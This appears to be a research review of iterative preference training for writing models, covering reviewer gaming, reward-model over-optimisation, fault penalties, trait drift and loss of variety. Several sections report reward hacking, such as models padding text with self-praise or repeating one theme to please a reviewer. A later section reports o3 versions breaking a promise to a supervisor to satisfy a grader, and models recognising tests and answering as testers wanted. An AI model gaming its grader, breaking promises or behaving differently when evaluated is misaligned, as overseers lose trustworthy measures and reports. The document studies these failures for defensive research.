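| Draft | Score | Characters | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | top |
| B | 4.5 | 1,700 | top |
| C | 3.9 | 1,400 | none |
| D | 3.1 | 2,400 | bottom |
| E | 2.8 | 1,500 | bottom |

Scores run from 2.8 to 4.8, so the top tier begins at 4.3 and the bottom tier ends at 3.3. Choosing by score alone would pair A with E and teach the model that longer is better. The rule pairs B with D instead, so the better draft is the shorter one, but the difference in score falls from 2.0 to 1.4. With $\rho=0.4$, which Wu and colleagues used in their last round, the difference could fall to a fifth of the full range.

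The rule kept answers between about 1,950 and 2,060 characters over four rounds. In a version of the loop without judge training, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 in the fourth round shortened the answers from 2,063 characters to 1,806. The raw win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-controlled rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%, which suggests that the longer answers had won partly because of their length.

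#### Did judge training help?

Wu and colleagues ran the same loop with and without judge training, using the length rule in both.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, with judge training (%) | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |
| AlpacaEval 2, without (%) | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Arena-Hard, with judge training (%) | 24.2 | 25.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
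| Arena-Hard, without (%) | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |

After four rounds, the version with judge training led the version without it by about four points on AlpacaEval 2, using length-controlled scores. One round earlier, it led by only 0.6 points and was slightly behind on Arena-Hard. The final Arena-Hard scores have 95% intervals of roughly two points either way, so the two versions' intervals overlap. Judge training probably helped, but one run of each version isn't enough to say by how much.

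There is also little sign that better judging was the reason. Wu and colleagues tested this by having each version pick the best and worst of seven answers and asking GPT-4 whether it agreed. After round four, GPT-4 agreed 64.5% of the time with the version that had judge training and 64.4% with the one that hadn't. On 170 pairs for which GPT-4 had a clear preference, the figures were 57.4% and 53.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

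Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge was becoming less reliable. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to grade more generously as a result, and its average grade for answers from the same original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The rise therefore didn't reflect better writing, and grades clustered so close to the maximum make it hard to tell drafts apart.

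Wu and colleagues also tried an outside reviewer, the reward model Starling, which had worked well for Liu and colleagues. After one round, the model trained with Starling had a length-controlled win rate of 24.6%, slightly below its starting point, compared with 27.9% for self-judging. They suspect this was because Starling tends to favour long answers. A reviewer that helps one writing model may therefore not help another, and a single round of training is enough to test this.

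### Retraining a separate reviewer

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied a loop in which the reviewer is trained on new judgements in every round. Because human judgements would be expensive to collect, the experiment used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. The reviewers had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the writing model had 410 million.

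Each round began with new answers from the latest writing model. The gold model compared pairs of these answers for 1,000 prompts, a reviewer learned from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trained the writing model to get higher scores from that reviewer. Every answer had a gold score, so the experiment could directly show over-optimisation, the point where the reviewer's score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

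Wolf and colleagues compared three design choices. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the writing model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, with the best settings, the gold score stayed positive even when the model was far from that point, and the gap between the reviewer's scores and the gold scores had narrowed. Some over-optimisation remained under every setting, and the gains became small after three rounds.

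The reviewer can learn from the latest round's comparisons, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or every comparison collected so far. Using every comparison worked best by a clear margin, but training the reviewer takes longer each round, with four times as much data by round four. Part of the advantage may come from having more data. But reviewers that learned only from the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first-round reviewer, which had the same amount of data, so training on up-to-date drafts also helps.

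The loop can discard the earlier reviewers, average their scores, take the lowest score, or average their weights into one model. With the smallest reviewers, none of the combinations clearly beat using the latest reviewer alone. Combining scores requires running every reviewer on every draft, so by round four scoring takes four times the compute and memory. Averaging the weights avoids this. The larger reviewers gained more from combining scores and came close to the results of training one reviewer on all the data.

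**Where the writing model starts.** Restarting from the fine-tuned model in each round was the most reliable choice, although it discards the previous round's training and so limits how much the model can improve. Continuing from the latest model keeps that training, including whatever the model learned from the reviewer's mistakes. Models that continued over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, even though their reviewers kept improving. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting from a blend of the weights before and after the previous round. Those models improved steadily but did not catch up with the ones that restarted, and blending could not fix the worst runs.

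CycleResearcher had neither of the protections that worked best in the simulation, because its reviewer never changed and each round continued from the previous one. The comparison is limited because Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning per round with a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, whereas Weng and colleagues made one cautious pass over their pairs. CycleResearcher may never have moved far enough to collapse. The simulation also supplied true judgements without human effort, but for a paper-writing model, 1,000 new comparisons per round would mean asking experts to read up to 2,000 papers.

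### Longer runs and human judges

Almost all of these scores come from language models. Yuan and colleagues' 50-prompt comparison is the only human test in any of the experiments so far, and Wolf and colleagues' gold standard is itself a reward model. In Liu and colleagues' loop, the reviewer and the test were not independent, because the reviewer, Starling, had learned from GPT-4's rankings and GPT-4 then judged the results. Chen and colleagues chose some settings by their score on AlpacaEval 2, although they checked one of these choices on Arena-Hard. Biases that the reviewer and the judge share would look like progress in such tests.

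None of these runs went beyond four rounds. The main longer example is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that plays characters in Meta's chat apps. For each version, the team started again from the same Llama 3.1 model, as Wolf and colleagues' results would support, and applied fine-tuning followed by preference training and reinforcement learning. It also retrained its reward models on a growing collection of human preferences.

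Those reward models show how quickly a fixed reviewer can lose accuracy. One trained on preferences up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of the pairs in its latest batch, but on only 56% to 58% of the pairs in the three batches collected over the following months, where guessing would give 50%. After retraining on all the data up to December, the reward model was right on 74.2% of the December pairs. The conversations and the product changed over those months as well as the writing model, so a reviewer in a closed loop might lose accuracy more slowly.

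From version 8 onwards, Nie and colleagues tested each model for a week by giving some users the new version and others the old one. Every version except version 12 increased use of the product, seven of the eight tested. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure in the series, but its users engaged 2.9% less deeply. On internal testers' conversations, the reward model scored the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time, so a warning was available before release. The share of replies with emojis had also jumped. Reply length, which the team monitored and controlled, stayed at 50 to 65 tokens throughout.

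The team now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60% over the previous version and treats a rate above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation. It derived those limits from a handful of releases, and they may not suit other reviewers. The experiment also measured how much people used a chatbot, not how well it wrote. Still, use mostly rose over 15 versions, which suggests that gains need not stop after two or three rounds when people keep supplying new judgements.

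## Checking reviewer scores against outside judges

A rising reviewer score can mean that the writing is improving or that the model is gaming the reviewer. To tell which, a developer can score drafts from each saved version of the model with a second measure that was not used in training. If the reviewer's score keeps rising while the second measure falls, the model is almost certainly gaming the reviewer. If the second measure only levels off, the evidence of gaming is weaker, because that measure may be too coarse to detect further improvement.

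The outside measure also has to be free of the reviewer's biases. Human readers are the usual safeguard, but having them read whole research papers is slow and expensive.

### Experts and the best of a hundred papers

Weng and colleagues asked three researchers in language processing to rate papers by the 12B CycleResearcher. Each paper they rated had been selected from 100 that the model wrote, using CycleReviewer's scores. This selection raised CycleReviewer's mean score from 5.36 to 7.02, compared with 5.69 for accepted human papers. The average score from the harshest of its simulated reviewers rose from 3.52 to 6.01.

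Each expert spent a week reviewing 20 anonymised papers close to their own field, ten by CycleResearcher and ten by AI Scientist. The experts followed the ICLR 2024 reviewing guidelines and were told to look for flaws in the experiments.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's mean score | Human mean score |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, single draft | 5.36 | – |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
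| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| ICLR 2024 submissions | – | 5.5 |
| Accepted papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |

The human scores in the last two rows come from the conference's own reviewers, who may have been more lenient than the three experts. The 6.4 is also inflated because the conference accepted papers partly on the basis of those scores, so 5.5 is the fairer comparison.

The sample is small. If the 30 ratings of CycleResearcher covered 30 different papers, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the mean of 4.8 has a standard error of nearly 0.3. The lead over AI Scientist is about three standard errors, and the same experts rated both systems, so it is probably real. The gap between 4.8 and 5.5 is less certain because it depends on how strict the three experts were.

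AI Scientist's papers allow a rough correction for the difference in scales. The experts scored them about 0.7 points lower than CycleReviewer did, although the two sets may not have contained the same papers. Subtracting 0.7 from CycleReviewer's 7.02 gives 6.3, still 1.5 points above the experts' rating. Subtracting 0.7 from its 5.36 for single drafts gives about 4.65, an estimate of how the experts would have rated them. On this estimate, selection raised the reviewer's score by 1.66 points and the experts' by only about 0.15.

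Random error in the reviewer's scores could explain most of that shortfall. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 1.66 implies that scores for drafts of the same paper have a standard deviation of about 0.66. If the drafts' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, as assumed earlier, differences in quality account for only a fifth of the variance in scores. The selected draft would then be about 0.34 points better than an average one, and the other 1.3 points would be random error. There are too few expert ratings to distinguish a gain of 0.34 from one of 0.15.

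This kind of luck matters less in training, where random errors partly average out over many pairs. The gap between 7.02 and 4.8 is therefore a poor estimate of how far training alone inflated the scores. Preference training raised CycleReviewer's score by 0.24 points, a seventh as much as selection did.

The experts' ratings on individual criteria hint that CycleReviewer consistently overrates what a paper adds to the field, though it judges how well a paper reads much as people do. On the four-point scale for contribution, the experts gave the selected papers 2.2, while CycleReviewer had given single drafts 2.60. For presentation, the experts gave 2.8 and CycleReviewer 2.70. For AI Scientist's papers, the gap between the experts and CycleReviewer was also larger for contribution than for presentation.

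To find out whether preference training improved the papers, experts would have to compare unselected drafts from before and after it. If a single human score has an error variance of 1.56, as estimated earlier, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.24 points would require about 450 pairs of papers, or 900 reviews, compared with the 60 reviews in the study.

### Two reviewers for creative writing

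Short texts are easier to check. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3, with two kinds of reviewer, mainly on writing tasks in Chinese. The scalar reviewer, which learned from about 200,000 human preferences, read one response and returned a number. The pairwise reviewer, which learned from about 10,000 pairs, read two responses together, wrote down principles suited to the task, criticised both responses and gave each a score from 0 to 10.

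The runs also used different training methods. Training on the scalar scores used GRPO. For the pairwise reviewer, Jia and colleagues picked one response at random from each group and compared the others with it. Responses that beat it received an advantage of +1 and the rest received −1, so a narrow win counted as much as a wide one. They discarded the prompt if nearly all the responses won or nearly all lost, because the randomly chosen response was then probably an outlier.

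The model trained with the scalar reviewer learned to praise its own work. It often ended its responses by claiming that they met the user's request well, whether or not they did.

| Model | Mean response length | Of which self-justification |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reviewer | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise reviewer (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 |
| Separate model with supervised fine-tuning only | 1,251 | 125 |

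The scalar-trained model's responses were 580 units longer, and 359 of those units were self-justification. The rest of the text was also longer, similar to how chat assistants' responses grow over training rounds.

Before training, the scalar reviewer had looked like the better choice. It agreed with people 64.7% of the time on one set of held-out writing preferences and 62.8% on another, compared with 57.5% and 54.8% for the pairwise reviewer. Agreement with people on existing text is evidently a poor predictor of how reliable a reviewer will be once a model trains against it. The experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer or the training method protected Writing-Zero, because both changed together.

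#### When the outside judge is fooled too

Jia and colleagues used two outside measures, which gave conflicting results. One was WritingBench, a public benchmark covering 100 kinds of writing task. The other was a reward model that they trained on human preferences for responses to their own 211 test prompts.

| Model | WritingBench | Team's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
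| Trained with scalar reviewer | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The scalar-trained model had the highest WritingBench score in the comparison, although many of its responses had degenerated into gibberish. Jia and colleagues struck out this score in their results. A developer relying on WritingBench alone would have thought the scalar reviewer was working well. The team's reward model ranked the two runs correctly, but it was trained on judgements for the same prompts used in the test, and few developers will have such judgements.

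Starting from a fine-tuned model made the choice of reviewer matter much less. When Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own fine-tuned model, it scored 3.69 on their measure with the scalar reviewer and 3.93 with the pairwise one. They also had people compare responses to 166 prompts. The pairwise version won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. Against the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning, the pairwise version won 47 and lost 13, so people did notice the benefit of reinforcement learning. CycleResearcher also began from a fine-tuned model, which may have made its choice of reviewer matter somewhat less too.

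### Two hundred steps against one reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked reviewer gaming throughout training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories, using 200 steps of a version of GRPO. At each step, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on people's preferences between stories, scored each one.

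The outside measure was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which another language model grades 96 stories on 22 criteria to produce a score from 0 to 100. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8 by the final step.

By then the model was writing about one theme whatever the prompt, and almost every story contained the word "galactic". A reader shown just one story about a galactic empire might not object to it. The repetition is visible only across many stories, and the reward model scores them one at a time.

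The habits also spread to the reasoning the model writes before the story, even though the reward model never scored that text. The share of reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

Baldo and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, in which the model replies to patients as a clinical counsellor and the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score rose while the outside benchmark score fell, and the share of replies beginning with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. The benchmark score fell most on the criterion that covers natural language and freedom from repeated phrases.

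### Penalties that change during training

Their remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model but subtracts penalties that another language model writes while training is under way. Every five steps, this proposer reads 32 recent drafts along with their scores. It looks for faults in the drafts that the reward model favours and describes each fault precisely enough to check in a single draft. At most one new penalty enters the list each time, and only if the fault appears in drafts for at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new draft against the whole list. The reward becomes

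$$r_t(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j}h_j(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the draft shows fault $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Suppose one story scores 12.4 and shows three of the listed faults, while another scores 11.3 and shows none. The penalties reduce the first to 10.9, so training now favours the second. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled drafts triggers it.

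The proposer listed 15 faults in the stories. By step 15 it had flagged garbled text fragments, and by step 40 it had flagged a tendency to raise the stakes to a cosmic scale. Later penalties covered sentimental epilogues and villains who change sides after one short speech.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Mean, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
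| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

In both tasks, the run with the lower reward-model score had the higher benchmark score. For the stories, the reward models' scores differed by 1.26 points. Given that gap, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that readers would prefer the story from the unpenalised run 78% of the time, but the benchmark's judge preferred the story from the other run.

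The penalties slowed the gaming but didn't end it, and the benchmark score for stories still fell 1.6 points from its peak. Stopping the unpenalised run early would also have helped, but less, because its best version scored 58.9, below the penalised run's score at step 200.

One weakness is that GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, so the penalised run may have learned to avoid what that model in particular marks down. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same conversations, and the advantage of the penalties was at least as large as under GLM 5.2. They report no such check for stories. The fall in the unpenalised run is more reliable evidence, since GLM 5.2 had no influence on its training.

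Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising a model for the faults a monitor detects can teach it to commit faults the monitor misses. They propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, which developers delete after training. In their experiments, which used only small models and simple monitors, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors had not detected.

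#### Why retraining the reward model was not enough

A list of known faults could also be used to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They paired high-scoring replies that showed none of the listed faults with replies to the same prompts that showed at least one. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so before training a new reward model.

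As before, training against the new reward model raised its score, while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Most of the faults were new. The original reward model had encouraged long explanations and reassurance, while the faults under the new one included sign-offs as short as "Night." Replies that asked several questions at once appeared under both.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the old reward model predicted held-out human preferences correctly 78.48% of the time and the new one 78.61%.

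Retraining the reviewer did reduce over-optimisation in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, but they retrained it in every round and labelled each round's new drafts with the measure that defined true quality. Baldo and colleagues retrained once, with new labels based on faults already on the list and the old reward model's scores. The new pairs could correct the listed faults but held no information about faults the model would learn next.

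### What carries over to training in rounds

CycleResearcher's loop differs from these experiments in its reviewer and in the amount of training. CycleReviewer was trained to imitate written reviews, whereas both scalar reward models were trained on people's choices between two texts. Any reviewer that learns from examples can have consistent errors, so CycleReviewer carries the same risk, but its particular errors will differ. It might come to give papers higher scores for using a fashionable method or a standard set of comparisons, rather than for a subject such as galactic empires.

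The story experiment involved far more optimisation. Over 200 steps, Baldo and colleagues' model wrote 102,400 stories, about as many drafts as CycleResearcher would write in 25 rounds, and the reward model scored fresh text throughout. Their result shows what can happen after long training against a fixed reviewer, but not that it would happen after two or three cautious rounds.

Developers could use the same kind of penalty when training in rounds by subtracting it from the reviewer's scores before choosing the best and worst drafts. The pause between rounds also gives people time to read drafts and write penalties themselves. $\lambda$ would need adjusting to the reviewer's scale. For CycleResearcher, the spread in scores implied by best-of-100 selection would put the best and worst of three drafts about 1.1 points apart on average. Three half-point penalties on the higher-scoring draft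 would therefore reverse a typical pair.

Timing matters, because a penalty works only if some drafts for a prompt show the fault and others don't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a formula for GRPO that makes this precise. Suppose a share $p$ of drafts show some behaviour, and their rewards are on average $g$ standard deviations above the rest. Advantages average zero across a group, so drafts with the behaviour have a mean advantage of $(1-p)g$. In each batch, the log-weight that the model gives to the behaviour then changes by

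$$\Delta=\kappa\eta\,p\,(1-p)\,g$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training set-up. For the same $g$, the change is 25 times as large when half the drafts show the behaviour as when 1% do. A favoured habit therefore spreads slowly at first, like the padded drafts in the earlier example. A penalty that makes $g$ negative starts just as slowly if 99% of drafts already show the habit.

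A late correction is even harder with few drafts per prompt. If 97% of drafts share a habit, only about 9% of groups of three include a draft without it, compared with 39% of groups of sixteen. In the other groups, every draft receives the same penalty, so the ranking doesn't change.

The formula also suggests measuring two things before training begins: how common a pattern is in the fine-tuned model's drafts, and how much more highly the reviewer scores drafts that have it. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which draws on 318 training runs, found that these two numbers together predicted changes in behaviour better than the starting frequency alone. For a paper-writing model, the patterns might include long titles, large claimed improvements or particular phrases in the abstract. These measurements cover only patterns that someone thinks to look for, and they may miss one that is very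 rare at the start.

### Does the model learn to aim at the grader?

A model can learn to exploit a reviewer's preferences without representing the reviewer at all. If stories about galactic empires score well, training makes the model more likely to write them out of habit. A model might instead learn to infer what the reviewer rewards and produce that. The two behaviours can look identical during training, but only the second would change if the model's beliefs about the reviewer changed.

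Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or realise it is being tested. So they changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that present the preference as fact.

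Suppose the documents convince a model that the grader likes a certain style of code, and the model adopts it. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

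$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader prefers } f)-R(\text{users prefer } f)$$

where $R$ is how often each copy writes in style $f$. If the copies use it in 80% and 30% of their answers, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap.

They applied the test to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favoured the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the models' preference between the two changed comparatively little over the run.

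The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), extends the test to honesty. A model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership wants honesty. When those preferences were swapped, the rate was 9%. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

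Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat. This training strengthened reward-seeking in an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, where the average gap in the grader's favour on short programming tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The increase was much smaller in a model based on Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

These are all coding tasks, where unit tests and grading scripts give a model many clues about how its work will be scored. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen reward-seeking, because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make such traits more common. Without such measurements for a writing loop, one can only reason that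 a model trained to write one kind of document for one reviewer has less need for a general strategy. CycleResearcher is therefore more likely to have learned habits that suit CycleReviewer than a general aim of pleasing graders.

The reasoning passages in Baldo and colleagues' experiment fall in between. A model that names the forum its prompts came from has recognised something about its training, but that alone doesn't show it was reasoning about the reward model. The contrastive test could settle this for writing models. One copy of a paper-writing model would be given text saying that reviewers reward theory and readers want experiments, and the other copy would be given text saying the reverse.

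If a writing model did write to suit its grader, an outside AI judge would be a weaker check. The model could infer from the prompt that a judge will score the text and write to suit that judge, so a high score would no longer show how it writes for ordinary readers. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues examined recognised such set-ups as tests and chose the answer they inferred the testers wanted.

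## Experiments on drift over successive rounds

Over several rounds, the writing may drift, becoming more uniform or more cheerful, even if the reviewer ranks every pair of drafts correctly, because training on the better draft also reinforces its other traits. When a model games its reviewer, by contrast, it raises its scores by exploiting the reviewer's mistakes. A more accurate reviewer would therefore reduce gaming but might not reduce this kind of drift.

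When a habit spreads, drift and gaming the reviewer are easy to confuse. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes a clear case of gaming. A reward model biased towards certain kinds of formatting labelled the pairs for iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the model's formatting was about as biased as that of a model trained in a single pass on 60,000, and the bias kept growing. To study drift separately, researchers need a loop with no reviewer to game, or one with exact grading.

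### Planting a trait

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied repeated training without a reviewer in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model a trait by training it on a small set of examples, then trained a series of models, each on the outputs of the one before. The seven traits included sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"). After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100, separately for the strength of the trait and for coherence. Most of the questions were everyday ones, such as how to stay awake.

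If $s_j$ is the trait score after $j$ rounds and $s_{\text{seed}}$ is the score of the model that first received the trait, a run counts as amplification when

$$\max_{j\geq 4}\left(s_j-s_{\text{seed}}\right)\geq 15$$

A trait that starts at 40 has to reach 55 in the fourth round or later. Roe and colleagues chose a 15-point threshold to stay above the noise in the judge's scores.

In the supervised version, a fresh copy of the initial model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers in each round. Traits mostly persisted or faded. Bliss stayed roughly level when each round had 250 or 1,000 examples, and in some series it lasted for 20 rounds without growing. Some runs with very small datasets amplified a trait, but the effect was fragile. The lucky trait grew in a model that had received 24 seed examples and died out in one that had received 26. When the team repeated amplifying runs with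 new random seeds but kept the original seeded model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again. When the team also retrained that model, only 1 of 170 did. For sycophancy the counts were 5 of 40 and none of 40. The few runs that amplified sycophancy are worrying nonetheless, because the models still gave fluent answers while praising plans such as giving up medication.

Roe and colleagues got different results with DPO, which they tested on one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four of the traits, excluding sycophancy. The chosen answer in every pair came from the latest model and the rejected answer from the initial one. When each round continued from the last checkpoint, the bliss and lucky traits grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Cynicism grew moderately, and a tendency to give reckless advice hardly grew. When each round restarted from the initial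 model, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each round, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second round.

Amplification usually damaged the writing. One lucky model from the supervised runs ended up replying almost entirely in emojis, and its coherence score fell sharply. The damage under continued DPO was easier to miss because coherence scores mostly stayed high. But the average sentence had become far shorter by the fourth round, and the bliss model wrote strings of fragments such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore."

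### Why continuing makes such a difference

A rough calculation accounts for most of this pattern. Let $D_j$ be how far the model has moved from the initial model after $j$ rounds, in the direction of the trait. Pairs that set the latest model's answers against the initial model's push in that direction, and they push harder the more the two models differ. Suppose one round of training moves a model by $k$ times the current distance. A model that continues from the last checkpoint adds this to the distance it has already covered, while a model that restarts has only the new movement:

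$$D_j=(1+k)\,D_{j-1}\ \text{(continuing)},\qquad D_j=k\,D_{j-1}\ \text{(restarting)}$$

With $k=0.5$, four rounds multiply the distance by about 5 if training continues and by about 0.06 if it restarts. Continuing amplifies the trait for any positive $k$, but restarting amplifies it only if $k$ is above 1, meaning that a single round overshoots the model it is learning from. More pairs and a higher learning rate both increase $k$, and the one exception used both.

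If training reached the exact DPO solution, $k$ would be $1/\beta$. Roe and colleagues used values of $\beta$ from 0.025 to 0.4, so $k$ would have been at least 2.5 and the restarted models would have amplified their traits too. They didn't, presumably because training on 40 to 160 pairs a round leaves a model far short of the exact solution. Restarting is therefore a less reliable safeguard than the experiment suggests, and it could fail if a developer trains much harder in each round.

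Keeping the weights from round to round is not enough on its own to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues also trained one model continuously on documents it had written, with no rejected examples, and found no significant amplification. The growth under DPO seems to require both weights that carry over and a preference for the same direction of change in every round. The reference model may matter too. It was the model that each round started from, so the comparison between continuing and restarting changed both the starting weights and the reference model, and cannot separate their effects.

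### From a built-in preference to a real reviewer

The experiment represents a case where people always prefer the newest model's answers. A reviewer in a writing loop usually compares two drafts by the same model, so a trait grows only if the reviewer tends to choose the draft that shows more of it. If the more optimistic of two drafts wins 52% of the time, the net push towards optimism is 4% of what it would be if that draft always won. This could still add up over thousands of pairs and many rounds, but Roe and colleagues' results don't show how quickly.

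Drift can occur even when the reviewer's preference is correct. If clear papers tend to have short sentences, a reviewer that rewards clarity will choose drafts with shorter sentences, and the model may learn to shorten its sentences as well as write clearly.

This kind of drift is hard to catch early. In the continued DPO runs, the first models scored about the same on the trait as the initial model, and the score rose only later. The preference was evidently amplifying a difference too small for the judge to measure. A flat score after one round is therefore weak evidence that the score will stay flat.

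CycleResearcher started each round from the previous round's weights, as did the runs that amplified traits. But its negative log-likelihood (NLL) term adds supervised training on the model's own chosen drafts, and traits mostly persisted or faded under that kind of training. If the NLL term supplied most of the training signal, as the printed formula implies, a trait would have been less likely to grow from round to round.

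### Losing variety when the grading is exact

In mathematics, researchers can rule out gaming by checking each solution against an answer key. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for several rounds on maths, coding and general-knowledge questions. They used the key to mark answers, then paired right answers with wrong ones for DPO. Accuracy rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off or dipped slightly.

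One of the models, Mistral-7B, was sampled for 50 answers to each problem after every round. The variety of these answers was measured by the share of short word sequences that were distinct, how much the answers differed in meaning, and the number of distinct equations. All three measures fell round after round, under both supervised training and DPO, and among both correct and incorrect answers.

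Much of the gain in accuracy came from the same narrowing. Wu and colleagues gave the original fine-tuned model up to 64 attempts at each problem that a trained model had newly solved, and it solved nearly all of them. Training had mainly made the model more likely to give a right answer that it could already produce. That is useful for maths problems, but it is less clear that a writing model improves by learning to give its most reliable paper every time.

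In theory, training with an exact answer key should leave the proportions of different correct solutions unchanged. Every correct solution gets the same reward, so the exact DPO solution would multiply all their probabilities by the same factor. But real training uses only a few samples. Suppose a model uses an unusual method in 5% of its correct solutions, and training samples five correct solutions to a problem. The unusual method will be missing from all five 77% of the time, and the methods that did appear will then gain probability at its expense. Over many rounds, rare methods can disappear by chance even though they earn the same reward, just as gene variants can disappear from small populations through genetic drift.

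Temperature has a similar effect through the NLL term. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the model's token probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them. At CycleResearcher's temperature of 0.4, the power is 2.5, so a model that learned to imitate its own drafts exactly would become more confident each round. A choice between two words that starts at 60 to 40 would become 73 to 27 after one round and 93 to 7 after two. Weng and colleagues' small learning rate would have kept the real change well below this, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on the reviewer. They didn't report how varied CycleResearcher's papers were before and after training.

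#### Choosing varied pairs

*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) tracked the same loss of variety over six rounds of DPO with an NLL term, again on maths problems with Mistral-7B. Variety declined steadily in the ordinary loop, and faster when the model wrote 50 solutions per problem instead of 10. This may be because a larger pool more often contains both right and wrong answers and so yields more pairs to train on.

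They tried two remedies. The first kept the solutions from all earlier rounds in the pool. The second discarded solutions that were extreme outliers in meaning, then built each set of training examples one solution at a time, always adding the one that increased variety most. The table shows results on GSM8K with 50 solutions per problem, taken from each method's best round. Both measures of variety are for correct solutions.

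| Method | Distinct word sequences | Difference in meaning | Accuracy, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% |
| Keeping earlier solutions | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6% |
| Choosing varied solutions | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6% |
| Both | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% |

Choosing varied solutions accounts for most of the improvement, and accuracy hardly changed. On a harder set of problems, the combined method also produced more varied text, but the model solved only 58.6% of the problems at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 60.6% for the ordinary loop. More varied wording evidently doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of useful ideas.

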